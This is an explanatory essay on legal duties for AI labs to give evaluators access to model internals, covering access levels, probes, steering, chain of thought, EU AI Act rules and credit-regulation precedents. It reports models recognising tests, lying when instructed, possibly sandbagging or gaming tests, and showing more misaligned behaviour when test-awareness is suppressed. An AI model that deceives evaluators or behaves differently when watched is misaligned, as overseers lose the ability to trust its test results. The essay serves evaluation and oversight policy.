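# Should the law require AI labs to open their models' internals to evaluators, and how does that demand rank against other safety demands?

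## What evaluators can see of an AI model

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model or a lab's safety practices. Many labs also let external evaluators, whom they do not employ, run tests. Most external evaluators judge a model by how it responds to the inputs they send. Some want the law to require labs to give them more access, up to the numbers inside the model. Whether the law should require this depends a good deal on what each kind of access lets an evaluator find out.

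*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for outside testing. A lab's staff cannot foresee every risk of what they build, and the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also gains from releasing it early. Outside testers include commercial firms, non-profits such as METR, and government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government institutes' tests have found faults that labs then fixed before release. The lab's managers read the results first, since they decide on the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending the full report to executives, the board and in some cases a regulator, and a shortened one to other stakeholders, including customers, investors, insurers and the public. Some findings also reach the public through the system card, the report that a lab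 publishes about a new model.

A language model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The software splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers each layer computes are called activations, and they are new for every text. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and a formula converts the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A gradient measures how much a result would change if an input, a weight or an activation changed slightly.

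### Levels of access

Much of the vocabulary for describing evaluators' access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took part of it from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations, and the amount varies widely. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the lab built the model and how people use it, such as training data, source code, documents and the lab's own test results. A lab could share many documents but no activations, or the reverse.

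Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the weights stay on the lab's servers and the evaluator sends programs to run there and gets the results back. In principle, this permits every white-box technique on their list. It matters for any legal duty because evaluators can study the weights without having a copy of them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these categories into three packages, AL1 to AL3. Each package combines access to the model, information about it and time to work, and each includes the one before. The levels are meant to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says external evaluators should get.

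| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, also to versions without training to refuse harmful requests; reasoning text; safety filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model; topics in and out of the training data; safeguards; the lab's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Adds the lab's test methods in detail and the settings under which the model runs | At least 20 business days |
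| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and the safety filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

An evaluator without even AL1 has to wait for the finished product and test it through its filters and usage limits. AL1 lets the evaluator check, before release, whether a model that refuses a request could carry it out, by giving the same request to a version that has not been trained to refuse.

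AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to detect. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in ten thousand attempts, an evaluator who can only sample may need tens of thousands of queries to notice it, whereas the token probabilities can reveal it after one. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to test whether an ability that seemed absent comes back after a little training. At AL3 the evaluator can read and alter the model's computation, use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and compare the lab's published results with the transcripts behind them.

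The two schemes differ slightly, so anyone drafting a statute would have to choose between them. Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning at AL2, since labs have offered it to outsiders before. They put fine-tuning at AL3 only when the evaluator writes the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise. Both papers mention some activations under grey-box access, yet the list for AL2 contains none. If a law granted only "grey-box access", evaluators would not know whether they could look at any activations.

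### Is this reply a lie?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests lie detection on four language models at increasing depths of access. In the detectors' training data, a reply counts as a lie if the model had an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. For example, a model's denial that the Danube flows into the Black Sea counts as a lie if the model had such an instruction and otherwise answers that question correctly. This definition is usable because it requires no theory of what a model believes.

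An evaluator can tell from the reply text that the answer is false, but not whether the model could have given the right one. With black-box access, the evaluator can ask again in different words or in a different setting, and a correct answer the second time makes it less likely that the model simply did not know. This method works tolerably for factual questions about rivers, but badly for questions to which the evaluator has no answer key, such as what the model would do if nobody were checking its work.

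Token probabilities help a little in working out why a model gave a false answer. If the answer was "no", with a probability of 0.55 against 0.45 for "yes", it looks like a guess. At 0.99 it does not, but we would expect a probability that high whether the model was lying or had firmly learned an error, so the probabilities alone don't show which it was.

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can use a probe, a small classifier that reads these internal numbers. To train one, researchers collect replies labelled as honest or as lies, run each through the model again and record the activations at a chosen layer. Goyal and colleagues average these over the tokens of the reply and compress them to 256 numbers. The probe multiplies its inputs by its own weights to produce a score. Training adjusts those weights until the scores fit the labels, and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers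 then test the probe on statements held out of training. The labels are the weak point, because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples. If every lie followed an instruction to lie, the probe may have learned to detect traces of the instruction.

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer tools describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in activations and answer written questions about them. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle adds a rescaled copy of the activations being studied to its own before answering. Its training examples pair activations with questions whose answers the researchers know from the text that produced the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce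 Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used no prepared questions. Instead, one model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the result is close to the original.

Anthropic used an oracle in this way for the system card of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The model had refused to help disguise test prompts, and the oracle's descriptions of its activations included "Dialogue structure with harmful request requiring refusal", which fitted the reason the model had given. An evaluator should still treat such a description as a lead to check, because these tools can produce fluent but false text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders produce verifiably false claims about the text in the model's context.

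Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher first finds a direction that corresponds to a concept, for instance by subtracting the average activations on dishonest replies from the average on honest ones. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at one or more layers, or subtracts it to suppress the concept. The weights do not change, and the effect ends when the researcher stops steering. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists caution and fairness among the qualities that evaluators could strengthen this way to measure how the outputs change. In the Danube case, the evaluator would strengthen honesty and ask again. If the answer changes to yes, the honesty direction evidently had some influence on the reply, which a probe alone cannot establish. The evaluator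 would also want to repeat the trial with questions whose true answer is no, in case steering simply makes the model say yes more often.

Fine-tuning, which alters a model's weights, is suited to detecting lies of omission, in which a model claims not to know something it does know. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on a few correct answers in the same field, then asks about facts that those examples did not contain. If the copy suddenly starts answering correctly, that suggests the original already had the knowledge. But because the fine-tuned copy is a different model, its answers are better evidence of what the original could have said than of why it claimed not to know.

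### Chain of thought

Many models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If this text contains a sentence such as "I should give the wrong answer here", it can settle the Danube question. Evaluators can read it without a probe or a specialist's help. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access and include it in AL1, partly because it helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back.

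A model's chain of thought is still output. The model produces it token by token, as it does the answer, and nothing forces it to write down everything that affects the answer. The text does influence the answer, because the model takes it as part of its input. An incriminating chain of thought is therefore strong evidence against the model, but an innocent one is much weaker evidence of innocence. The activations contain whatever the model computed, written down or not, but nobody can read them without a tool, and the tool may be wrong.

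### Evaluation awareness

All behavioural testing assumes that a model acts in a test roughly as it will act in use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, separately from the tendency to think about the difference and act on it. A model that does act on it can mislead an evaluator by behaving well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, or exploit the test to get a better score.

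Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Models sometimes write that they may be in a test. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 work with a database that nobody had set up, the model wrote that this might be "a test scenario". Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without saying so.

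According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined that year to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement on whether a model's aims are the intended ones) of a leading model. It declined because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the lab as Anthropic.

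A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say that they are in a test. But an evaluator with black-box access has trouble finding out whether this is true of a particular model, because more tests of the same kind produce evidence that is open to the same doubt. The two remedies are to make the tests more realistic and to look inside the model. The second made access urgent, because a probe might detect recognition that the model never puts into words, and steering might suppress it during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) steered a model that they had trained to behave differently in tests, adjusting its activations so that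 it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An external evaluator would need AL3 to try this on a lab's unreleased model.

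## Four duties a law could impose, and four ways to write them

A law that gave external evaluators AL3 would let them try that experiment on a lab's unreleased model. But people who want the law to "require white-box interpretability" may instead want labs to look inside their own models, to publish how they did it, or to hold a model back until they understand it. A regulator would need different evidence to show that a lab had broken each of these four duties.

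| Duty | What the lab must do | What proves compliance | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Let external evaluators read and alter the model's weights, activations and gradients, if only by running programs on the lab's servers | Logs of the evaluators' programs, and the evaluators' own account of what they could run | Refusing access, or granting it too late or too narrowly for the tests to run |
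| Use | Apply interpretability methods in its own risk assessment | Dated records of the analysis and of its effect on the release decision | Doing no such analysis, or doing it and ignoring the result |
| Disclosure | Describe its methods and results in enough detail for an outsider to check or repeat them | A document from which a competent outsider can do so | Leaving out or misstating something the outsider needs |
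| Understanding | Show before release that it understands the model to a set level | A pass in a test that the regulator chose beforehand | Releasing the model without a pass |

The access duty is the easiest to police, because evaluators know what they received. It also leaves most of the work to the evaluators, who need staff able to make sense of the model once the lab opens it. The required depth of access could vary. Brundage and colleagues would make it proportional to an audit's scope and to the level of assurance that the auditors want to give. At the lower of their four assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

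The use duty falls on the lab's own staff, and it is much easier to fake. A lab could train one weak probe, file the result and release the model as planned. To catch this, a regulator would need both the probe and the minutes of the release decision, so it could judge whether the decision could have come out differently.

For the duty to understand a model, the regulator first has to choose a test, because understanding has no standard measure. It could ask the lab to predict the model's answers to new prompts, or to detect lies that the regulator had planted in a test version. Both tasks are testable but much narrower than what most people would mean by understanding a model. For example, a lab might detect every planted lie without knowing why the model tells other lies.

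### A hard case

Suppose a lab finds a direction in its model's activations linked to evaluation awareness. In its own tests, it suppresses that direction so that the model behaves more as it would with real users. External evaluators can only query the unmodified model.

The first half of this has happened. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic suppressed such representations in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. The second half is hypothetical, but if it happened, the lab would know about misbehaviour that the evaluators had no good way to find, and the evaluators' report would be more reassuring than the lab's own results.

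The lab has complied with the use duty and fulfilled its purpose. It would breach the duty only if it saw the misbehaviour increase and ignored it.

Whether the lab has broken the access duty depends on how the statute is worded. If it lists weights, activations and gradients, offering only queries is a breach. If it requires "appropriate access", the lab can argue that queries were appropriate. A cleverer lab could comply even with the strict version by letting evaluators run programs on the internals of the ordinary model while keeping the direction to itself. The evaluators could look for the direction themselves, but they might spend half of their few weeks rebuilding what the lab already has.

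Whether the lab met the disclosure duty depends on what it reported. If it reported only the results from the ordinary model, it is in breach. If it also explained how it found the direction, where and how strongly it suppressed it, and what the model then did, it has probably complied. Yet no outsider could repeat the experiment without the model, so a disclosure duty that requires repeatable methods must also require some access to it.

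How a lab treats outsiders does not affect whether it passed the test for the understanding duty. Finding a direction that changes the model's behaviour also does not show that the lab knows why the behaviour changes.

A lab could therefore behave this way and plausibly argue that it had broken none of the four duties. Apollo Research proposes a rule that would cover this case. The rule, called access parity, requires labs to give external evaluators access functionally equivalent to what their own evaluators used. A lab may depart from this only if it can demonstrate that the access is unnecessary, or that an alternative lets outsiders test equally well for loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The lab in the hard case would be in breach unless it could prove one of these exceptions, and it would struggle to call the suppression unnecessary after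 relying on it in its own tests.

"Functionally equivalent" means that the lab must let evaluators run the test but can keep the underlying materials. It could withhold the direction and offer a version of the model with a setting that turns the suppression on or off, which Apollo Research calls a steerable endpoint. This would take little extra work, since the lab has already built one.

Parity has two gaps. First, evaluators who have never heard of the suppression cannot ask for it, so the law must also require labs to tell evaluators, or at least the regulator, what access the labs' own tests used. Second, a lab that never looks inside its models owes outsiders nothing under parity, and there is a dispute over whether this would discourage labs from looking. Apollo Research also asks for a minimum level of access that does not depend on what the lab did: the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning,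 versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the intermediate activations. Apollo tests labs' models before release, so it would receive the access it recommends. That is a reason to check its argument with some care, though the logic of the hard case does not depend on who makes it.

### What a usable disclosure contains

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "our deception probe raised few alarms". An outsider can do nothing with it. To check the claim, they would need at least the following:

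- The examples on which the lab trained the probe, or a fair sample, and how it labelled them. With these, a reader can judge whether the probe detects lies or only instructions to lie. For a steering direction, the equivalent is the two sets of prompts that the lab contrasted.
- The exact version of the model, the layer, and the tokens over which the lab averaged the activations. Further training changes activations, so a probe fitted to an early version may fail on the one that customers use.
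- The rate of false alarms and the rate of misses, at the threshold that the lab actually used.
- Results on kinds of case that the training data did not contain. Held-out examples from the same template are too easy.
- What the lab tried that did not work.
- A control that should fail, and some test of whether the internal feature affects the model's behaviour at all.

A lab might prefer to report one summary score, such as AUROC, instead of the error rates. That score doesn't show whether a probe is useful, which also depends on how rare lies are and how many flags someone has time to read. Suppose 20 replies in 10,000 are lies, and a probe catches 90% of lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest replies. It will flag 18 lies and about 100 honest replies, so roughly five flags in six are wrong, even though its AUROC could easily be above 0.95.

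Failed attempts matter because a lab can choose from many layers and training sets when it builds a probe. If half of 50 test replies are lies, a probe that has learned nothing has about a 3% chance of classifying 32 or more correctly by luck. A lab that tries a hundred such probes should expect about three to score that high, and if it reports only the best one, readers will mistake luck for modest success.

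The case for a control comes from an experiment in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026). A language model acted as the auditor and wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy, under ten conditions that differed only in the evidence it received. Some of the evidence came from inside a second, small model as it processed the passage. A few of these internal items came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features that researchers label. Each autoencoder entry gave the layer, the feature's number, the token where it was most active, the stretch of text, the model and tool versions, and a caveat. These fields are a reasonable template for a lab's disclosure, at least for identifying what the lab measured.

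In one condition, Yoo swapped the internal evidence for evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor. The auditor cited 9.65 pieces of evidence per report, against 10.13 when it had the right internal evidence. Human reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5. Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. In those reports, the auditor had read the passage properly but cited irrelevant internal evidence for its findings. Only three of the 39 contained a warning that the evidence was weak.

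A reader who checks only whether a report sounds right would miss this. Including a comparison that ought to come out negative protects against it. In the hard case, the lab would suppress a random direction by the same amount and show that the model's behaviour does not change in the same way. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the lab has removed evaluation awareness or merely disturbed the model.

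More evidence did not make the reports better either. In reports based on internal evidence alone, claims were less well tied to the passage than in reports based on extracts from the text (3.25 against 4.52), and evidence was misused more (2.50 against 1.00). Reports based on both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful than those based on extracts alone, but the combined package held about seven times as many items, so the cause is unclear. Larger packages were associated with more misuse and no more usefulness. This suggests that a lab should attach each internal finding to the transcript it is supposed to explain and leave out the rest.

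Yoo also ran a causal check, separate from the reports. This meant copying activations from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right answer came back. On questions about whether a clause obliges or merely permits, a single layer restored about 20%, which passed the threshold. No layer passed when Yoo reworded the prompt, so a disclosure that reported only the first wording would have been accurate but misleading.

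The models were small, the auditor was not human, and the answer was always in the passage. An evaluator looking for deception may have no text to check against. We can therefore infer little from the scores about how well a professional evaluator would do with a lab's disclosure. Still, the swapped-evidence test takes little effort, and any regulator could copy it.

### Four forms of rule

After choosing a duty, a legislature has to decide how to write it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A rule can prescribe a method, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can set an outcome, such as a limit on emissions, and let the firm decide how to meet it. Or it can require the firm to follow a documented process for studying its own hazards and planning what to do about them.

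Coglianese and Lazer do not count disclosure as a separate form. When a rule is meant to inform the public, they treat disclosure as the goal, which the regulator can pursue through any of the other forms. When a rule is meant to make managers pay attention to a problem, they treat disclosure as a basic kind of process rule. Disclosure is worth treating separately for AI because a lab can publish a great deal about a model without planning anything.

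In their analysis, the government should set an outcome if it can measure that outcome cheaply. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, it can prescribe a method. If neither condition holds, the best remaining option is to require a process, because the firm knows more than the government about what would work.

Interpretability is in this last position. The outcome people want is a model that does not deceive anyone, and evaluation awareness makes that harder to measure. The methods aren't stable either. Activation oracles date from 2025 and natural language autoencoders from 2026, so a statute prescribing the best tool of 2024 would have covered neither.

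US meat inspection changed in a similar way. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of processing, choose the points at which they can control them, set a limit for each point, and record what they do when a reading exceeds the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. Under a similar use duty, a lab would list the ways its model could mislead a test, decide when in training to look inside it, fix in advance the result that would delay a release, and keep the records. The regulator could enforce this without knowing which probe is best, but it would have to be able to examine the model itself, so the law would also need to impose the access duty.

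Coglianese and Lazer also work out when a process rule must also require firms to carry out their plans. Let C be the cost to a firm of making a plan, and M what the firm gains or loses by carrying it out, which it learns only after planning. With no law, the firm plans if its expected gain, E(M), is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. Massachusetts made firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The firms had found savings while planning, so M was positive and the law did not need to force them to act.

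A lab that studies its model's internals may also find problems it is glad to fix. But if the lab finds that the model behaves worse when it detects no signs of a test, it will probably have to delay the release, and M is then negative. A law that required only the analysis might lead to nothing more. Coglianese and Lazer think that regulators probably most often need to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. They also warn against enforcing the follow-through alone, because firms can then avoid it by not planning or by hiding what they found.

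The other duties suit other forms. A legislature can safely write a prescriptive rule only for access, because a list of what evaluators may read and run does not depend on which technique turns out to work. A disclosure duty can prescribe the fields of the document and leave the methods open. The understanding duty is by nature an outcome rule, which requires a measurable outcome, and nobody can yet measure this one. If a legislature imposed it now, the regulator would have to choose between a test that every lab passes and one that none does, with no scientific basis for anything in between.

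Lawmakers must also choose how specific to make each requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places every requirement on a scale from broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to specific rules. Rules give firms more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date, and firms may comply only superficially or exploit loopholes. The paper gives Volkswagen's diesel emissions as an example. Principles adapt better, but they make it harder to tell whether a firm has complied. The right level of specificity can differ between requirements in the same law.

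Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulation start mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build expertise. The rules would become more specific as good practice emerges. US nuclear regulators went the other way, starting with detailed requirements and loosening them from the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

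The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions. Two of them, that risks are poorly understood and that labs are best placed to invent safety practices, hold for interpretability. The weakest is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Judging whether a lab's probe was adequate takes much the same knowledge as specifying a good one, and a regulator without that knowledge would accept whatever the lab did. This is another reason to make the access requirement specific from the start, because external evaluators can then supply some of the judgement the regulator lacks.

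### "State of the art"

A law can avoid both vagueness and early obsolescence by requiring the "state of the art" and letting another body define it. Schuett and colleagues distinguish three levels of rules: statutes passed by a legislature, regulations issued under them by a regulator, and voluntary technical standards written by a standards body. The lower levels can be much more detailed than the statute, and the regulator can change its rules without a new act of parliament. In the EU, a firm that follows a standard from one of the appointed bodies is presumed to comply with the law behind it.

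With such a clause, the duty changes as the science does. Apollo Research argues that because labs have begun to suppress evaluation awareness in their own tests, a test for loss of control that cannot do so has fallen behind the best available practice. It therefore wants guidelines under the EU's AI Act to spell out what counts as state-of-the-art access, which would not require amending the Act. A regulator could also remove verbal descriptions of activations from the list if they turned out to contain too many false claims, whereas a statute that named the tool would oblige labs to keep using it.

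The drawback is that labs largely determine the state of the art. Only they can try a new technique on the most capable models, and if a lab keeps its best method secret, that method won't become part of the standard. A lab planning a release in March also needs to know whether it must already use a method published in January. To settle this, a regulator could publish a dated list of expected methods and revise it at fixed intervals. The standard would adopt new methods a little more slowly, but labs would be much more certain of what it requires.

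### A precedent in credit and banking

US lenders that use hard-to-explain models have long had to give reasons to people they turn down, which resembles the disclosure duty. Bank supervisors have also long issued guidance on checking models before relying on them, which resembles the use duty.

The duty to give reasons is in Regulation B, a federal rule on fair lending. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a lender that rejects an application must state the principal reasons and accurately describe the features it actually considered. It does not have to explain how or why a feature counted against the applicant. A letter could give the length of the applicant's credit history as a reason without further explanation.

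In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, on how the duty applies to decisions based on complex algorithms. The bureau also objected to lenders' common shortcut of picking the closest match from a checklist of sample reasons. DS News reported that the bureau considered this illegal if the reasons on the list do not sufficiently reflect the actual one. Lenders had to give the specific reason even if it would surprise or anger the applicant.

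Firms complied in two ways. Some kept to "interpretable" models, simple enough for staff to see what drove a score. Others built more complex models and used separate tools to work out which inputs had affected the score. One such tool, SHAP, divides an applicant's score among the input features. Vendors disagree about which approach is better. Zest AI (2025) argues against interpretable models and warns that inferior methods of explanation can produce inaccurate notices. The company sells software for complex models, so it has an interest in calling its rivals' methods inferior. Still, if the company is right, some applicants have received letters that met the rule's formal requirements but gave the wrong reason.

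It is harder to establish how faithful the explanations were in general. The non-profit FinRegLab studied this with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school, in the project behind *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short paper from the project, lists seven financial technology companies as participants, alongside open-source tools including SHAP. The researchers examined fidelity (whether an explanation matches what the model did), consistency and usability. To examine consistency, FinRegLab used different tools to answer the same questions about the same lending models and compared the answers.

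If two tools give different principal reasons for the same refusal, at least one of them would be a poor basis for a letter. Even if they agree, both may be wrong about the model. The project tested tools on models, so it could not establish how many letters had given a wrong reason. Applicants can't tell either, because they cannot see the model. Readers of a system card are in the same position, and the remedy for both would be error rates for the explanation method and someone with access who can check them.

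On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular interpreting the regulation, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The circular was one of 67 documents withdrawn, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* mentions several on credit refusals by AI or complex models. According to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did not dispute the content of any of them, but withdrew them because its policy had become not to issue guidance. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal a regulation, so lenders still have to give reasons, but they no longer have an official account of what an honest reason looks like when the model is complex. A legislature that cares whether AI labs' disclosures are faithful should therefore put the test of faithfulness in the statute or in a binding rule under it.

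The supervisors' guidance has changed more. Banks had used SR 11-7 since 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what else the agencies rescinded that day, including 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

The new text describes three parts of validation. A bank examines whether the model's design is sound, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitors it in use. Under the first part, the text says that "interpretability measures" may be more practical than examining the theory behind a model, and gives comparison with other models as the alternative. Bank supervisors have treated interpretability as one acceptable kind of evidence and left the choice to the bank. The guidance also covers models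 bought from vendors, who may withhold the code, the data or the method, a difficulty similar to the one an external evaluator with black-box access faces. The bank should still develop an understanding of the vendor's model and monitor its results.

The guidance contains no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving", and it leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

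## What laws and bills say about access to model internals

Bank supervisors left generative AI out of their new guidance, so an evaluator who wants to examine a frontier model's internals has to rely on laws written for AI. Few of these laws mention internals. The strongest one in force is a European law that lets the European Commission demand a model's weights. The main US state laws require labs to publish safety documents. A bill in Congress would give auditors broad access but doesn't name activations or gradients.

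### The European Commission's power to look inside

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on labs whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these labs must evaluate the model with tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not mention interpretability, so it would require labs to look inside their models only if doing so had become part of the state of the art. A lab that relies on behavioural tests will argue that it hasn't.

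A separate provision covers access, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives its text as amended to July 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model if the lab's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can request access through an API, which lets other software send queries to the model, or through other technical means, "including source code". Source code alone is of limited use because what the model learned is in the weights.

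The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August 2026 and allows the Commission to demand the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation does not define "system state" or mention activations, but a natural reading includes them, since they change as the model processes a text. On that reading, inspecting the state covers probes and modifying it covers steering. A lab could reply that the phrase means only the software around the model, such as an agent's stored notes, but the Commission could still use the weights and infrastructure to compute activations and gradients itself. In effect, the Commission can ask for the model access in AL3, the deepest of the three packages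 that Charnock and colleagues describe.

The Commission can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation does not limit it to that. This resembles the access parity that Apollo Research wants, except that under parity a lab would owe the access automatically, whereas the Commission has to request it. If a lab suppressed evaluation awareness in its own tests but let outsiders query only the ordinary model, the Commission could demand the version used in those tests, but it would first have to know that version existed.

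A request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the components it wants and set a time limit. The lab may not impose technical constraints that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the lab to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a lab that could read the test questions could train its next model on them.

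Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, so a university group or a non-profit such as METR cannot invoke it on its own. The Commission finds experts through an open call, from which it may keep a standing list, or appoints members of its scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The organisations that already test unreleased models usually do so by agreement with labs, so the Commission may have to choose between the most experienced evaluators and the most independent ones. A lab may object in writing to the expert appointed to examine its model.

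According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the access request as the most significant part of the evaluation power, and labs that refuse one face fines. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Article 92 requires labs to open a model only when the Commission asks, so planning to release one does not by itself trigger the duty.

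### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers routine testing before a release. Independent experts drafted it to show labs how to meet their duties under the Act. Measure 3.2 of its safety and security chapter commits labs to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, but no interpretability methods.

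Appendix 3.4, on the resources that evaluation teams need, covers access to internals. Labs promise these teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". The appendix also lists the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also get relevant training data, past results, computing power, engineering support and enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days.

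Appendix 3.5 extends the same resources to external evaluators by reference to Appendix 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) therefore lists activations, gradients and logits as examples of access that labs owe external evaluators. That is a fair reading, but the commitment to external evaluators has more exceptions than the one in Appendix 3.4, and it narrows once the model is on the market.

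| | Lab's own evaluators | External evaluators before release | External evaluators after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the lab owes access | In every full risk assessment | The same, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the lab searched early and found nobody qualified | While the model is on the market, with the same exception for similarly safe models |
| Internals | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | The same, by cross-reference | None named |
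| Other access | Chain of thought; version with the fewest safeguards | The same | Most capable version on the market; version with the fewest safeguards; chains of thought of both |
| Conditions | Relevant expertise | Relevant expertise, information security and a confidentiality agreement; background checks for access to unreleased weights | The lab's published selection criteria |
| Reporting | In the lab's report to the AI Office | Attached to the lab's report, within the limits of confidentiality | The lab may not normally delay or block publication for more than 30 business days |

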